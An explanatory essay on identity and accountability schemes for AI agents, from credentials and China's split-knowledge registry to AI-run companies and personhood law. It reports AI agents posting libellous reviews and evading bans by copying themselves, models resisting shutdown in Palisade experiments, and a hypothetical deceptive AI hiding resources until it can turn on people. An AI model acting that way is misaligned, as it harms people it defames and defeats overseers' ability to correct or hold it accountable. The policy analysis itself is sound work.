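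*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, much as each Boeing 747 has a serial number. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up facts such as its safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. A working contact would have been useful to Scott Shambaugh while MJ Rathbun kept running. But an instance's ID doesn't have to include the operator's name, and instances can be short-lived. If Dora Finch's agent started a new session for every review, the baker would need the ID of the session that wrote the false one.

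South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), would connect an agent with a user and a list of permissions. Their design extends the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. Suppose Holm Street Bakery's web shop accepts agents' orders only with such credentials. An order from Finch's agent would work roughly like this:

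1. The operator logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed credential saying who the operator is.
2. The agent gets a credential of its own, which describes the agent and contains its public key.
3. The operator signs a third credential that refers to the other two and says what the agent may do: buy food, for up to £20 an order, until Friday.
4. The agent writes the order, signs it with its private key and sends it with the credentials.
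5. The shop's software checks the signatures and the date, makes sure nobody has revoked the permission, and compares the price with the limit.

An agent's permissions can let an order for two croissants through and block one for two hundred pastries at the last step, so nobody has to argue afterwards about whether the operator authorised the larger order. Permissions help much less with libel. The operator could allow the agent to post restaurant reviews, but the social network's software can't check whether a review is true.

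Personhood credentials, which Adler and colleagues described in 2024, connect an account to a person without revealing who it is. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that each applicant is a real person and gives each person only one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential, using a different pseudonym on each site so that neither the sites nor the issuer can connect the accounts. A network that allowed one account per credential could stop one operator from running Dora Finch, Milo Crane and fifty other reviewers. It couldn't stop the operator from running only Finch, because the operator is human and can lend the credential to the agent. If Finch then libels a bakery, the baker can't use the credential to find out who the operator is.

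### China's split-knowledge design

China has built a system that aims to hide an operator's name from businesses but not from the courts. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) call its method split-knowledge binding in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. Some of them work for organisations that run the system, so they know it well but also have an interest in its reputation.

Two government bodies each hold half of the link between an agent and a person. The Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of the police, has the person's name and a reference number but never sees the agents. The State Information Center, which belongs to the national planning agency, has the same reference number and a list of the agents registered under it, but never sees the person's name.

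To register Finch, her operator would pass an identity check once, including a face scan, and then register the agent's public key with the centre. Companies would go through a business register instead. Whenever the agent contacted a business that asks for credentials, it would present a new proof that a verified person operates it. The business would keep the proof, which contains neither the name nor the reference number.

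To find the operator, a legal authority would first compel the State Information Center to disclose the reference number for Finch's agent. It would then separately compel the ministry to say whose number it is. Only the authority would see both answers. The baker couldn't take either step without persuading the police or a court to act.

The split gives operators some protection. A hacker who breaks into either database gets only half the link, and a platform has no names to sell or leak. But as He and colleagues say, no technical barrier stops a state from getting both halves by ordering both bodies to answer. The operator receives no notice of the search, and no overseer can currently combine the two bodies' logs to look for abuse. Government agencies can also ask the centre to block a person's agents, and it is unsettled how that person could appeal.

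Other designs would require less trust. Several institutions could each hold a share of a cryptographic key, so that a name could be revealed only if enough of them took part. He et al. concede that this would resist abuse better, but say it would have meant rebuilding the national identity service, which already returned anonymous results. European digital identity wallets let users choose what to reveal, but this allows a user who has done something wrong to reveal nothing.

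He and colleagues argue that their kind of design is defensible only where courts credibly constrain the authority that opens the link, and they decline to judge whether China's courts do. For an operator who mainly fears platforms collecting too much data, the design is much better than showing an identity card to every website. It offers little to someone whose agent publishes criticism of the government, because the same government controls both halves of the design.

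### A company run by AIs

All the credentials so far are meant to lead to a human, or at least to show that one is there. Arbel and colleagues argue that "thin" identity, the link to a human principal, won't be enough. Their argument has three premises:

1. Operators can't foresee or watch everything a capable agent does, so making only operators liable leaves some harm undeterred.
2. Agents pursue goals and adjust to costs, so a penalty that gets in the way of those goals can change their behaviour, whether or not they are conscious.
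3. A penalty works only if it falls on whatever has the goals.

The law can satisfy the third premise only with "thick" identity, which means dividing AI instances into lasting units with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna gives Betty no reason to stop.

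With software, it's hard to say which copies count as separate individuals. Arbel and colleagues recount shutdown experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted less when the instruction said to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. At least some models therefore behave as if their copies matter, and punishing one copy might not deter the others in the way legal punishment is meant to.

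One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would list its owners and its public keys. The company would legally act only when an AI signed with the company's private key or with a more limited credential issued under that key. For example, an AI manager might let one copy of itself read the company's email and let another spend up to $100. Anything a credential holder signed would bind the company, which couldn't argue that a subordinate had acted outside its role.

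Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from this arrangement without anyone having to work out where one AI ends and another begins. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so the AIs that run an A-corp can achieve less if a court takes its assets for wrongdoing. They therefore have a reason to share powerful keys only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that share keys carelessly run out of money, and the survivors should behave more like single agents.

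Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties can work on software even if it has no desires, because only behaviour matters. This is a good argument if agents do respond to penalties. Their evidence is an online simulation in which language models adapt to changing legal incentives. But adapting to a penalty in a simulation is much easier than giving up a real goal because of a lawsuit that may come next year.

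They also consider the danger that a deceptive AI will behave well until it has enough resources to turn on people. They answer that courts can see and seize an A-corp's wealth, and that other A-corps would want to stop a rogue. This helps if the AI keeps its resources where courts can see them, but a deceptive AI has good reason to hide them. They respond to the fear that AIs will come to own much of the economy by arguing that the gains from automation will go to somebody anyway, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

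Arbel and colleagues also promise to deal with criminals who switch identities and with catastrophic one-off harms, but their replies to objections address neither. One-off harms are a serious problem for the theory because a fine deters an agent only if the agent still needs money afterwards. An agent that can achieve its whole goal in one harmful act has no further use for money.

### Ships and statutes

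An A-corp always has a human owner, but an agent might not. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, the victim would have nobody to sue.

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. A society could make an agent answerable in court without giving it a vote or settling whether it is conscious. Maritime law already does something similar. When a ship's owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the judgment. To be treated the same way, an agent would need what Leibo and colleagues call addressability, a stable name or address at which people can find it and impose consequences.

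Arresting an agent's software works less well than arresting a ship, because other copies may keep running elsewhere. Seizing the agent's money is more promising, but it requires somebody to hold the money in an account that a court can reach, which is much of what an A-corp is for.

By contrast, a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and Idaho and North Dakota have passed similar rules. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers.

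Utah's law probably wouldn't rule out an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company and not the software. Ohio's bill would rule one out, because AIs manage an A-corp. Rules like these are sensible insofar as they stop operators from offering a penniless agent as the only defendant. But they don't help a victim find the operator, and they don't solve the problem Leibo and colleagues raise of agents that have no owner.

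### Five hard cases

Suppose the social network bans Finch, and her agent copies itself, takes a new key and returns as Milo Crane. An instance ID would change. Under the Chinese design, the network couldn't see that the same person had registered both agents, so bans and bad reputations wouldn't follow the operator. The State Information Center could, because both agents would share a reference number. A personhood credential would block Crane if the network allowed only one account per person. An A-corp's copy would need a credential from the old company or a newly registered company of its own, and the registry would show whether both companies had the same owner.

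A swarm of agents may work for several principals at once. In a story by Arbel and colleagues, a man taps "Yes" when his assistant offers to speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults another company's model and a mapping service. Months later, the FBI arrives because some of his traffic went through a defence contractor's network. If every agent had signed its actions, investigators could trace each permission back to whoever gave it. The Chinese system is less precise because it lets sub-agents share their parent's key, and a trace of a shared key would reach the right principal without showing which sub-agent acted. Neither system would show whether the man, the assistant's maker or the mapping service had been careless, so a court would still have to divide the blame.

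A stolen credential is more dangerous than no credential, because the thief's signatures are valid and so provide convincing evidence against the wrong person. Narrow permissions limit the damage. Someone who stole the credential of Finch's agent on Thursday could buy only food, at no more than £20 an order, and only until Friday. In the Chinese system, a revoked credential fails the next time a business checks it, but someone has to notice the theft before the credential can be revoked.

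The A-corp is the harshest on victims of key theft. Whoever holds the key acts for the company, so on a strict reading the company would pay for what the thief did. That would make companies guard their keys carefully, but a court should at least hear proof of the theft, because a signature shows only which key signed, and the owner may not have known it was being used.

An operator can evade all of these schemes by never registering, unless somebody refuses to deal with the unregistered agent. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents that share rules agreed between organisations, and agents on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. An employer or a marketplace with agreed rules can turn away an unregistered agent. On the open internet, Finch's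 agent can use an ordinary browser and pass as a human.

Arbel and colleagues would therefore require businesses and platforms to check agents' credentials, and might make them jointly liable if they didn't. They say this wouldn't add identity checks for humans who act for themselves. That is hard to believe for a social network, because it can't tell which accounts belong to agents. To keep out unregistered agents, it would have to ask everybody for some proof, and a personhood credential is probably the least intrusive option.

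Finally, the registered owner may be a front. Suppose Finch belongs to a company with no money, and its owner on paper is a student paid £200 for the use of his name. Such people are called straw principals by He and colleagues, who expect a black market in them, as with earlier real-name systems. Because the Chinese system checks each person's identity only once, one student could register any number of agents.

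The same student could be listed in an A-corp's registry. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so he would normally lose only what the company owns. Courts could go further if the company had too little capital or concealed a fraud, but that helps the baker only if someone behind the student has money and investigators can find them. Compulsory insurance would help the baker more, because an insurer could pay even if the real owner stayed hidden.

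### What exists in late 2026

Many of these ideas are still on paper.

| System | What it connects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems | An instance with facts about it | Research proposal |
| Authenticated delegation | An agent with a user and permissions | Research proposal, based on login standards in wide use |
| Personhood credentials | An account with an unnamed human | Research proposal; World ID, which scans irises, is similar and in use |
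| Split-knowledge binding | An agent with a name, through two agencies | Built, with public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Algorithmic corporation | An act with a company and its owners | Proposal that would need new law |
| Companies' own agent registers | An agent with a sponsor | In commercial use |
| Signed web requests | A request with the service that sent it | In use, for example by OpenAI's ChatGPT agent |

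Commercial systems mostly solve easier problems. He and colleagues note that security vendors such as Okta and Ping Identity register each agent and connect it with a verified person or organisation. This is useful to a company that wants to know which employee set up an agent, but not to someone outside the company, such as a baker dealing with the agent. A website can tell from a signed web request that its visitor is ChatGPT's agent, but not whom the agent is acting for.

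He and his colleagues wrote while their system was still in internal testing, so they report no figures on use, misuse or traces. They promise to publish them later, where the government allows it. Registration is voluntary under current law, but agents may find it hard to operate without it if enough businesses ask for it.

On 26 June 2026, China's standards administration also released seven guidance documents on how agents connect with one another. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), officials wanted to improve traceability and identity management, on which there is no international consensus. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the framework is also meant to cut costs and encourage businesses to adopt agents.

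The United States is at an earlier stage. The standards agency NIST is publishing a series of non-binding blog posts on agent identity. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that let people and software into online services. The guidelines set out how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke these passes, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). They should help with stolen credentials, but they don't create an identity system for agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence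 official, said in August that government agencies had no unified way to establish an AI agent's identity.

### Should every agent have to register?

The best argument for compulsory registration is that agents can harm people who never agreed to deal with them. A bank can refuse an unidentified agent, but a pedestrian can't choose which AI-driven car hits her, and the baker never chose to deal with Finch. Arbel and colleagues add that some businesses would rather not know who is behind an agent, because checking costs money and might lose them customers. If credentials were voluntary, the agents that harm strangers would therefore be the least likely to carry them.

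But people have good reasons to use agents anonymously. An agent might look up a patient's symptoms, collect evidence against an employer or publish a tenant's complaint about a landlord. Pseudonyms protect these people only partly. He and colleagues acknowledge that each business in their system records which agent called and when, that businesses could combine those records, and that an agent which books one household's appointments reveals whose it is. A general registry would make it possible to link every such record to a name. A later government could also use the registry for purposes nobody approved when it was set up.

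From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the next year, partly because it saw no clear evidence that illegal posts had declined. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and people who publish through an agent could rely on that decision to challenge a requirement to register first.

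Compulsory credentials make the most sense for acts where the other side already needs to know whom it is dealing with, such as moving money, signing contracts or entering someone else's computer system. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their mandate, limited to areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. In those areas, a business can refuse an agent without credentials, and honest users lose little privacy.

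A mandate that covered reviews and other speech would expose many honest people and still miss an operator who passes an agent off as a human. The drawback of exempting speech is that Finch's agent would need a credential to order the baker's pastries but could accuse the baker of poisoning people without one.
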